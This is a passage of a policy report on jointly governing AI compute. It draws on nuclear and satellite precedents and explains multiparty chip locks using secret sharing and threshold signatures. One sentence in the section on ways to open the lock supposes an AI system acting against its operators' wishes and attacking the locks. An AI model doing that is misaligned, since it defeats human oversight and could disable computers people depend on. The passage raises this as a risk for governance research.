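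Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. In December the American plan received ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

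Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American policymakers expected their monopoly to last for years and saw it as a source of diplomatic power. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think very different circumstances might have, such as equal military power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

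*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI writers draw from this history, finds that most treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One study it cites concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders would suspect the same of any scheme that let the United States keep its data centres until China had stopped building its own. The two countries are closer to equality in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946, which should help. However, private companies own most of the facilities, so a government would also have to buy them out or compel them to take part.

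### Four working precedents

Four later, less ambitious ventures did come into operation. Urenco and Eurodif were set up to enrich uranium, Intelsat ran communications satellites, and the IAEA's fuel bank stores reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere.

| | Owners | Who decides | Location | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco (1970) | British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, a third for each country | Three governments, unanimously, on technology transfers and changes of owner | Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, United States | Still expanding, but lost designs to a spy |
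| Eurodif (1973) | France, with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian minority shares | France, as majority owner | France | Supplied its European owners but not Iran |
| Intelsat (1964) | Members, in proportion to use | Weighted votes, 60.1% American at first | In orbit | Worldwide service by 1969, privatised in 2001 |
| IAEA fuel bank (2010) | The IAEA | The director general, under rules set by the board | Kazakhstan | Stocked since 2019, with no known withdrawals |

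Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The British pilot plant went to Capenhurst in England, but the partners put the German one in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Ownership of the joint company, Urenco, has been split into equal British, Dutch and German thirds for more than fifty years, and Urenco's *GRI Index 2025* gives the same division. Urenco now also has a plant in New Mexico. At Almelo, new production lines will raise annual capacity by almost a third by 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026).

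A partner's veto was less useful for restraining the other partners. In 1978 the Dutch parliament tried to delay a Urenco contract with Brazil until Brazil accepted stricter controls on plutonium. Britain and West Germany pressed for the sale, and West Germany was preparing to build its own plant at Gronau, which gave them a credible way to manage without the Netherlands. The Dutch government had a veto but gave way later that year.

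In July 2026, the British government asked Urenco to support a programme to enrich uranium for military use. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), neither the Treaty of Almelo nor the later Treaty of Cardiff gives Britain's partners the legal power to stop it from building a military plant. The governments' joint committees also have no explicit power to refuse Britain centrifuges. But the partners could block the supply through the ownership structure of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges and is partly owned by Urenco. Owning part of the equipment maker may therefore give a partner more power over a plant in another country than owning part of the plant itself.

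Urenco's worst failure was in security. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972, and the firm had him translate documents about a German centrifuge. He took designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan in 1975 and led the programme that enriched uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The lapse at a Dutch firm exposed a German partner's secrets, and each additional partner in a joint venture brings more contractors who might make the same mistake. Pakistan needed years to turn the designs into working machines, whereas a thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model the same day.

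### Iran's share of a French plant

Iran's experience with Eurodif is the clearest warning for a country that hopes to secure supply by investing. France set up the company in 1973 with several European partners to build a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% stake through a 40% share in a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government lent $1 billion for construction and obtained the right to buy 10% of the output.

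After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped their payments and asked for the loan back. They later revived the programme and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

France could argue that Iran had broken the contract first, and many governments would have been glad that it withheld the fuel. But the plant was in France and the French government controlled exports, so Iran's shares gave it a claim to money but no way to get uranium. The refusal prevented one danger in the 1980s, but Iranian officials have often cited it to justify enriching uranium at home, in the programme that the IAEA has been trying to inspect ever since.

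### How the American share of Intelsat fell

The United States could have built a worldwide satellite network alone. It chose an international one mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

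They negotiated first with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out the United Nations and developing countries, which would have wanted one vote per country. The interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system.

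Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then proceed with those three allies alone, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

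The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreements promised a renegotiation, by which time everybody expected European technology to have improved. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over several years. Substantive decisions now needed two-thirds of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A member with 40% could still block such decisions alone, but the governors could override it if all but three of them agreed.

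No host government could seize Intelsat's satellites, because they were in orbit. But while the United States shared ownership of the satellites with other countries, it kept control of the rockets needed to launch them. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own Symphonie satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed only on condition that they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The condition strengthened European support for the Ariane rocket, which later took much of the world's launch business.

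### A reserve of fuel and a reserve of compute

The IAEA's fuel bank is for countries that lose their fuel supply for political reasons. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, at a metal works in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from an American charity with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, with 28 members voting in favour and six, including Brazil, abstaining. Several developing countries feared that suppliers would use the bank as an argument against letting them enrich uranium themselves.

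A country can buy from the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan if its supply has failed for non-commercial reasons, it cannot find another supplier, and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about the country's nuclear material. The IAEA's director general applies these criteria, so one supplier's objection is not enough to stop a sale. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China.

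A similar reserve of AI computing power would help companies that Washington has refused a licence for commercial or diplomatic reasons. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) mentions a "compute bank" that people could use remotely while its operators monitored their activity. The fuel bank's $150 million would have bought about 4,800 H100 chips in 2025, at about $31,000 each, excluding buildings and electricity. That many chips would be very useful to a drug-research company but would add little to what a leading AI developer already has.

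Unlike uranium, chips lose value in storage. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, an idle reserve's power relative to them would fall to a quarter of its original level after four years. The operator would do better to rent out the chips at a discount to customers who agree to leave at short notice when a member loses its supply. It would also have to keep buying new chips. Under the American rule of November 2026, a reserve in Malaysia or Brazil would need American licences for those chips, so the United States could let the reserve become outdated by refusing licences, without ever voting against a member's request to use it. A binding promise to license the reserve's purchases would therefore matter more to members than the reserve's size.

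### Chip factories with several owners

Urenco is the obvious model for a jointly owned chip factory. Suppose the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany own two factories in equal shares, one in Japan and one in Germany, and each country may buy a fifth of the chips. If the Japanese government then refuses to let the Dutch share leave the country, Dutch shareholders can sue for compensation, which Iran eventually got from France. To get the chips themselves, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from servicing the Japanese factory's machines, or persuade Germany to send more chips from its factory.

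The Netherlands already has the first of these options without an ownership stake. A Brazilian investor with a tenth of the same factory would have neither option and would be in much the same position as Iran. Brazil might do better to spend the money on chips delivered immediately, which would keep working whatever the host country later decided.

Chip companies already share factories in this way. TSMC owns 70% of a plant in Dresden, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The minority owners have a strong claim to supply in normal times, but TSMC owns the know-how and the German authorities license exports. Urenco's owners went further by controlling the technology together. ETC has supplied centrifuges to a French plant as a "black box", which the French operators may run but not examine or copy. Chipmaking tools could go to a host country on similar terms, but chip engineers constantly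 adjust their machines, and it would be very hard to do that without learning how the machines work.

Apart from voting rights, joint ownership may still be useful because owners can put their own staff in a factory, see its accounts and learn early if output is going somewhere unexpected. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants valued this kind of knowledge more than formal inspection.

### MAGIC, CERN and Intelsat for AGI

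Hausenloy and colleagues propose going much further than a compute bank, with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) Member countries would make cloud companies block any training run outside MAGIC that used more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would refuse chips, designs and chipmaking tools to countries that did not comply. MAGIC would build models slowly, in a secure facility, and make them more capable only after proving them safe. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

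The limit of 10²⁴ operations is the same as in the draft treaty on superintelligence, and models from many companies had exceeded it by 2025. The paper suggests that the limit should fall as training becomes more efficient. It does not discuss whether governments would agree to such a ban, and it proposes no voting rule. It argues that MAGIC would be legitimate because membership would be open, but concedes that security may require keeping most members out of the research. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, defends it as democratic oversight, with innovation going ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" judge it safe. Without a voting rule, it is unclear which leaders would make that judgment.

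The suggested site is a neutral, stable country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore would have been an awkward choice in late 2026, however, because it needed American licences for advanced chips, and the United States could have blocked the consortium's hardware by refusing them.

Many proposals for a "CERN for AI" use the same precedent for a less restrictive project. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that few could afford alone. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. A network of European AI researchers called for an equivalent in 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN in 2025. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the laboratory as an example of control through concentrated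 resources. But CERN is a poor model for a secret project that forbids all others, because it has no monopoly on particle physics, does no military work and publishes its results. It is a much better model for a public research centre. Scientists from countries without AI chips could use such a centre, and their governments would have an equal vote on how it shared out computing time, but no vote on who else could buy chips.

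The most detailed plan for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note that models the project on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

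Votes would be allocated by share, giving the United States 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or declaring a country in breach, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

How much the first condition restrains the United States depends on who else votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could meet the first condition alone. It would still need five of the other eight founders to meet the second. The draft treaty attached to the note requires only two-thirds of the votes, so as written it might not restrain the United States at all. Under either the note or the draft treaty, the other founders could not make a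 major decision over American objections.

Another 10% of the shares would go to all countries that respect the ban, half divided equally and half by population. Brazil, for example, would get about 0.15% of the project, which would be worth a great deal if AGI is as profitable as its supporters expect. It would not get a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

### What the host could do with its half

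Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the eight other founding countries. The American half would be eight times the average share of the others, so if the project broke up, they could match the United States only by pooling all their machines. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called for facilities to be distributed so that seizing them would give no country an advantage, and this division would not achieve that.

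Forethought therefore adds two technical safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also split the encrypted model among the founders so that nobody could use it without the consent of six founders.

Any one founder could apparently shut the project down, while running the model would take six. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance each year of using its switch by mistake or as a threat, independently of the others, the project would face a 17% chance of at least one shutdown a year. Requiring three founders to act together would cut that chance to 0.06%, but would also give the host more time to disable the switches. The host's engineers must unlock the split model to run it, and a government that seized the data centre at that moment might obtain a complete copy.

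Allies could also threaten to withhold EUV machines or chips. As in the bargaining over export controls, doing so would hurt their own companies. It would also work slowly against a government that already has what it needs, so the threat is strongest before the United States has built the data centres. Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies should agree on terms among themselves before they approach Washington, as the European countries did over Intelsat.

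### One project or several rivals

Critics of a single project object that it would concentrate more power than several competing projects would. If a company becomes too powerful, its own government can bring it under control. A national project has no government above it, but other countries can threaten war or cut off chipmaking equipment to get access to its models. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a consortium would weaken even this check, because it could include the entire chip supply chain and fewer strong countries would remain outside to oppose it.

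Forethought favours an international project but accepts that the project would be more centralised than regulated private companies and might lead to abuses of power. It argues that members of a coalition fear one another and will demand checks and balances. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

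The argument about the median leader works only if votes are fairly equal. Suppose each of the nine founders' leaders has a 5% chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, independently of the others. With one vote each, the chance that at least five of them do is about one in 30,000. If the American president has 52% of the votes, he or she decides every ordinary question, and the chance that a would-be dictator controls those decisions is one in 20. Only the rule on major decisions would give the other leaders any protection. The one-in-30,000 figure is also optimistic because it assumes independence, and authoritarian movements often spread from country to country.

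The reply's stronger argument is that without a joint project, rivals racing each other have less time to test their models, and one of them may win and face no competitors to restrain it. A consortium with weak checks is still an improvement if the likely winner is a project controlled by the American government alone. But if several companies and countries would otherwise stay roughly level for years, the consortium would replace real competition with a committee that Washington dominates. Readers who expect AGI to arrive suddenly and give its owner a lasting lead therefore have more reason to support a single project than those who expect slower progress that others can copy.

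A narrower monopoly would reduce the danger on either view. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that the Authority take over only what security required and leave everything else to countries and companies. Hausenloy and colleagues would exclude specialised AI from the monopoly. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, although more sites would be harder to secure.

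Forethought's draft treaty also borrows Intelsat's time limit. Members would have to replace this interim arrangement within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the Europeans could wait for better terms because they expected the American lead to shrink. If a country controlled the first AGI, its lead might grow instead, and its partners could have less to offer at the renegotiation than they had at the start.

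## Chips that need the consent of several states

Forethought's international project would split its encrypted model among the founders so that no government could run it alone. A similar lock could be built into chips, which would run small jobs freely but start a large one only after receiving a digital licence signed by several states. Most joint controls depend on governments keeping their word, and a government with data centres on its territory can ignore a vote it has lost. If the lock held, the chips there would not run a large job without a licence, whatever the government ordered.

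### A licence for each large job

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses multiparty control of chips as a way to share the power to start risky training runs. This builds on a simpler proposal, in which a security processor on each chip holds a certificate that a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Under multiparty control, the chip would process a workload only after all the designated parties had signed it. These parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

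The chip also needs a way to recognise a large job. One option is to let it exchange data at full speed within an approved group of chips and only very slowly with any others. Chips that train a leading model together exchange data constantly, so a small group would be of little use for that work. A licence would enlarge the group. It would have to name the chips, so that an operator could not copy it to another data centre, and set a limit on time or operations. For example, a licence for 10,000 H100s to run at half speed for 30 days would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

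In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a more general design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip's activity and check it against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. The design would be open source, and the rules could change after the chip was sold. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of international agreement that could use it. In one, the hardware only proves to other countries that its owner has kept the rules. In the other, the chips enforce the rules themselves, and members change those rules through signed updates. Governments would probably accept the first kind more readily, because a country that broke the rules would face complaints instead of a sudden shutdown.

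A chip with this kind of lock has to stop by itself when its licence runs out, because an operator could evade an order to stop by disconnecting it from the network. If a state fails to sign a renewal, the effect is therefore the same as if it had voted against it. Technical faults can also prevent renewal. If each of three states' signing systems were out of service 1% of the time, independently, a rule requiring two signatures would fail about 0.03% of the time and a rule requiring all three about 3%. A buyer worried about refusals would want any one state to be able to renew the licence, so that all of them would have to refuse to block it.

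*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites as a precedent the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which are locks that open only when several authorised people take part. This is a weaker precedent for requiring the consent of several states than it looks, because the locks kept control with the country that made the weapons. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s to weapons stationed in Europe, partly so that allied forces could not use the weapons without American codes.

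### Splitting a secret among three holders

To sign a licence, the issuer needs a secret number called a private key. The chip stores a matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them. The states therefore have to split the private key so that none of them can use it alone. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting secrets.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, and each holder gets a different point on the line:

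| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 8 |
| Japan | 2 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 14 |

Two points determine a line. The United States and Japan can see that the line rises by 3 in one step, so they go back one step from 8 and get the secret, 5. The United States and the Netherlands see a rise of 6 in two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

From its own share, the United States knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, 0 with a slope of 8, or 12 with a slope of 13, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. If the dealer chose the slope at random from all 17 values, including zero, every secret remains equally likely, so the United States learns nothing about the secret from its share.

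Without the remainders, Japan would know that 11 is the secret plus twice a whole number, so the secret would have to be odd. Modulo 17, the secret could also be 0 with a slope of 14, because twice 14 is 28, which leaves a remainder of 11. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number more than 70 digits long, so nobody can find the key by trying every value.

To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The dealer can also give some members more shares than others. If the threshold is three shares, and A has two while B and C have one each, the result is the same as in the earlier committee, where nothing could pass without A.

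### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method has a serious weakness for this purpose, because the computer that combines two holders' shares obtains the whole key and could then sign any number of licences without them. A threshold signature avoids this. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe such schemes as running a cryptographic algorithm without combining the key in any one place.

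A well-known example is FROST, specified by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *RFC 9591*. It produces a common type of signature called a Schnorr signature. A single signer with key *s* would pick a random number *r* for one use only, calculate a number *c* that depends on the message, and publish

*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

This formula only adds and multiplies, so two holders can each work out a part. The key in the example is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, so the American share has a weight of 2 and the Japanese share a weight of −1. Suppose *c* is 4 and the two countries pick 6 and 9 as their one-time numbers. The United States calculates 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17. Japan calculates 9 − 4 × 11 = −35, which leaves 16. The parts add up to 18, which leaves 1. A single signer with the whole key and a one-time number of 6 + 9 = 15 would get 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which also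 leaves 1. The two countries therefore produce the same signature without seeing each other's shares.

FROST does this in two rounds. The holders first publish commitments to their one-time numbers, then send their parts of the signature. Each holder uses two one-time numbers, combined in a way that depends on the message and the list of signers, to prevent a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. A holder who reused these numbers could reveal its share.

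The chip receives one ordinary signature, so neither it nor its owner can tell which states signed. Members would have to publish a separate record for buyers to know who had refused them. Alternatively, each state could sign with its own key and the chip could count the signatures. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, finds that counting also prevents anyone from giving approval alone and lets each member replace its signature algorithm separately. Existing systems built to check one signature would reject the result, but this matters less for a new lock, whose designers can decide what it checks.

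Porechna also considers a protected device that holds the complete key and signs once enough members approve. This design is simpler, but anyone who breaks into the device can sign alone, and the host country's government has the best opportunity to break in.

The internet relies on such devices for the root key of its domain name system, which lets computers check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), whose author helps to oversee the signing ceremonies as a community representative. Activating the key normally takes three of seven such representatives, and recovering certain backup material takes five of another seven, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. IANA, which operates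 the key, publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of each ceremony in its *DNSSEC Information*. People from many countries have shared control of the key in this way since 2010. But the two sites that hold the key are both in the United States, and the arrangement has never been tested by an American government trying to take it.

### Other ways to open the lock

The voting rule works only if the key is set up securely. Connolly and colleagues note that a dealer must choose the key at random, keep it secret and delete it after handing out the shares. Rival states would hardly trust one another to do this. Instead, each could draw its own random line and send every other member one point on it. Each member then adds up its points, and the total is its share of a key that nobody has ever known.

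The chip's designer could leave in a second public key or a hidden test mode, or make a mistake. An open design would let experts from every member state look for such flaws, but the factory might make a chip that differs from it. Inspectors could take a sample of chips apart and compare them with the design, but this would be hard for a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. A small, separate security chip made with older technology would be much easier to check. The factory might also keep copies of the secret numbers that individual chips use to prove their identity, and later use them to make a false report look genuine.

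Software updates are probably the most important weakness, because whoever can change the lock's software can change the voting rule. If a licence needs approval from two of three states but Nvidia alone can sign updates, then Nvidia, or a government able to give it orders, could remove the need for a licence. Updates should therefore require at least as many signatures as licences do. But a state that had discovered a flaw and was exploiting it could then try to delay the repair.

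The states that issue licences also have to know what they are signing. Details of a training run may be commercially sensitive, so *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about the run is true without revealing anything else. In FROST, a coordinator selects the signers and sends them the message to sign. The coordinator learns no secrets but can hold up an application by never sending it to the signers. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message, since otherwise they may approve whatever they are sent.

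Finally, the owner of a chip has it for years and can try to break the lock in private. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors they had physical access to. If each chip has its own key, breaking one hardly matters, but a method that works cheaply on thousands would defeat the scheme, so physical inspection would still be necessary. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might also attack the lock and use it to disable computers that other people depend on.

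### What the chip's maker keeps

A state that makes the chips can have some made without the lock. If the United States had an American factory make 50,000 unlocked processors for its own laboratories, Japan and the Netherlands would have no control over them, though they would keep their votes over every locked chip. The voting rule also cannot force a chip-making state to export newer chips or spare parts.

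Another advantage is secret access, which has a well-documented precedent. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned it and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. According to DW, more than 120 countries bought the machines, and even the company's employees did not know who owned it. The customers included South American dictatorships that cooperated in Operation Condor, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020). The Soviet Union and China, the countries most worth spying on, never bought any, while less powerful states with no comparable machines of their own relied on the company for decades.

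A joint chip lock would be more open than Crypto AG's machines if members could examine the design and take finished chips apart. But few states have the specialists and equipment to do this well, so the others would have to trust the maker or one of its rivals.

### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator told the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" and submit evidence. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts had called Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their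 location.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness, beyond the owner's control, that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He distinguished this from software that owners choose to install, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Nvidia later developed optional software that can help verify where its chips are.

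The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence at the time, and the Chinese government had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. But Nvidia could not prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained nothing hidden, and buyers knew that American politicians wanted new controls built into such chips.

Reber's objection is strongest against a switch that one company or government controls. If a licence needs several signatures, a thief has to steal several shares, and no single government can shut the chips down unless the rule gives it a veto. The objection still applies to faults in the lock, which might let an attacker bypass the signatures. China would also have little reason to accept a lock whose shares belonged only to the United States and its allies, however many of them had to sign.

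### How close the technology is

The signatures are much closer to practical use than the locks. FROST has had a public specification since 2024, and companies already use threshold signatures to protect digital currency. But FROST would not be safe against a large quantum computer, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow the existing signature standards that share this weakness by 2035, according to Brandão and Peralta. A lock would need either a newer algorithm from the start or a safe way to change algorithms later.

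NIST has standardised a signature scheme called ML-DSA that is designed to resist quantum computers, but it is awkward for several parties to sign with jointly. *TALUS* (Kao, 2026) explains that ML-DSA rejects some attempted signatures after a check involving the secret key. Parties that share the key must exchange extra messages to carry out this check together. The resulting delay would matter to a busy website but hardly at all to states that sign a licence once a month.

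In January 2026 NIST called for designs for threshold schemes and related tools. By October it had received 60 preview proposals, including FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, but full submissions were still to come. A state that wanted a thoroughly reviewed scheme would therefore have to wait.

No AI chip on sale is publicly known to require signatures from several states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" in 2024 and presented it as a subject for research. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought a version of their design could be in use by 2027. Some of the parts exist in Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, which can prove their identity and check that their built-in software carries Nvidia's signature. Nvidia alone therefore controls updates, and a joint scheme would have to share that control.

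Even a perfect lock would not cover the chips already in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would still provide an eighth of the total after three years, which would be far more than a single large training run needs.

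## Which states would join, and which would be left out

No voting rule, agency or chip lock can restrain the United States without its consent. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would have to accept limits too, and a worldwide arrangement would need China. Each would compare the benefits of joining with what it could get on its own. States that make no chips have much less to bargain with.

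### Why a leading state might limit itself

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2001) studied what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He starts with a state that suddenly has far more power than any other. It can dominate weaker states, leave them to themselves, or build institutions with them. Its leaders expect its lead to shrink and the institutions to outlast that lead, because governments find established rules hard to abandon. Rules written while the state is at its strongest can therefore protect its interests later, when it could no longer get such good terms.

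Weaker states fear that a leading state will exploit or desert them. If they expect this, they will obey reluctantly or combine against the leader, and forcing them to comply takes a lot of resources. The leader therefore offers to limit how it uses its power if they accept its leadership. They have to believe this offer, and Ikenberry thinks democracies are easier to believe because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials. In his account, the United States made this kind of bargain after 1945 through NATO, the IMF and other bodies, but failed to do so after the First World War, when the Senate kept it out of the League of Nations.

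In a review the same year, Randall Schweller objected that these institutions had rarely stopped Washington from doing what it wanted, and that fear of the Soviet Union better explained the allies' cooperation. The 1982 pipeline dispute gives his view some support, since CoCom did nothing to prevent the American sanctions.

The argument depends heavily on how long the leader expects its lead to last. Suppose free use of its power is worth 10 points a year to the leader while it is ahead and 2 points a year afterwards, and joint rules are worth 7 points a year throughout. Over 20 years, joint rules bring 140 points, and acting alone brings more only if the lead lasts longer than 12.5 years. If the rules have only a 50% chance of surviving the end of the lead, the break-even point falls to about nine years. A president who looks only four years ahead would choose to act alone, which brings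 40 points compared with 28 under joint rules.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States has the lead that Ikenberry's argument requires, but it is less clear whether its leaders expect to lose it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). American officials would have a reason to write lasting rules now if they agreed with him, but not if they expected advanced AI to extend the American lead.

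The US government has preferred deals it can change. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials would consider export applications case by case if the companies met extra security conditions, rather than presume refusal as before.

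By 11 May the Department of Commerce had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The approved total is more than 17 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Poland or India over three years. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 licences, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

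Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them. The approvals still matter to the allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments had been blocking their own companies' sales partly to slow China's progress in advanced chips, but they had no vote when Washington offered China such chips for a fee, whereas either could have vetoed the sale in CoCom.

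The American government has also used export controls on AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No other government had a formal part in the decision. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's order of that month disclaims one. A joint regime that covered only chips would not limit the American government's power over models.

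Ikenberry's point about open government holds up better, though this openness has drawbacks for allies as well as benefits. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, could fly to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act, and European ministers could question the US trade representative about it by video link. But when Europeans complained to the White House, it replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited by 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. A foreign government can lobby both branches, but a promise from one does not commit the other. The bill would also reduce the administration's discretion, because it would require the Department of Commerce to apply American controls if the allies had not matched them in time.

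The record of these two years gives little reason to expect the United States to bind itself soon. Ikenberry's argument would be more persuasive in Washington if Chinese chips improved quickly, or if the allies made coercion more damaging to the United States.

### What the allies stand to lose

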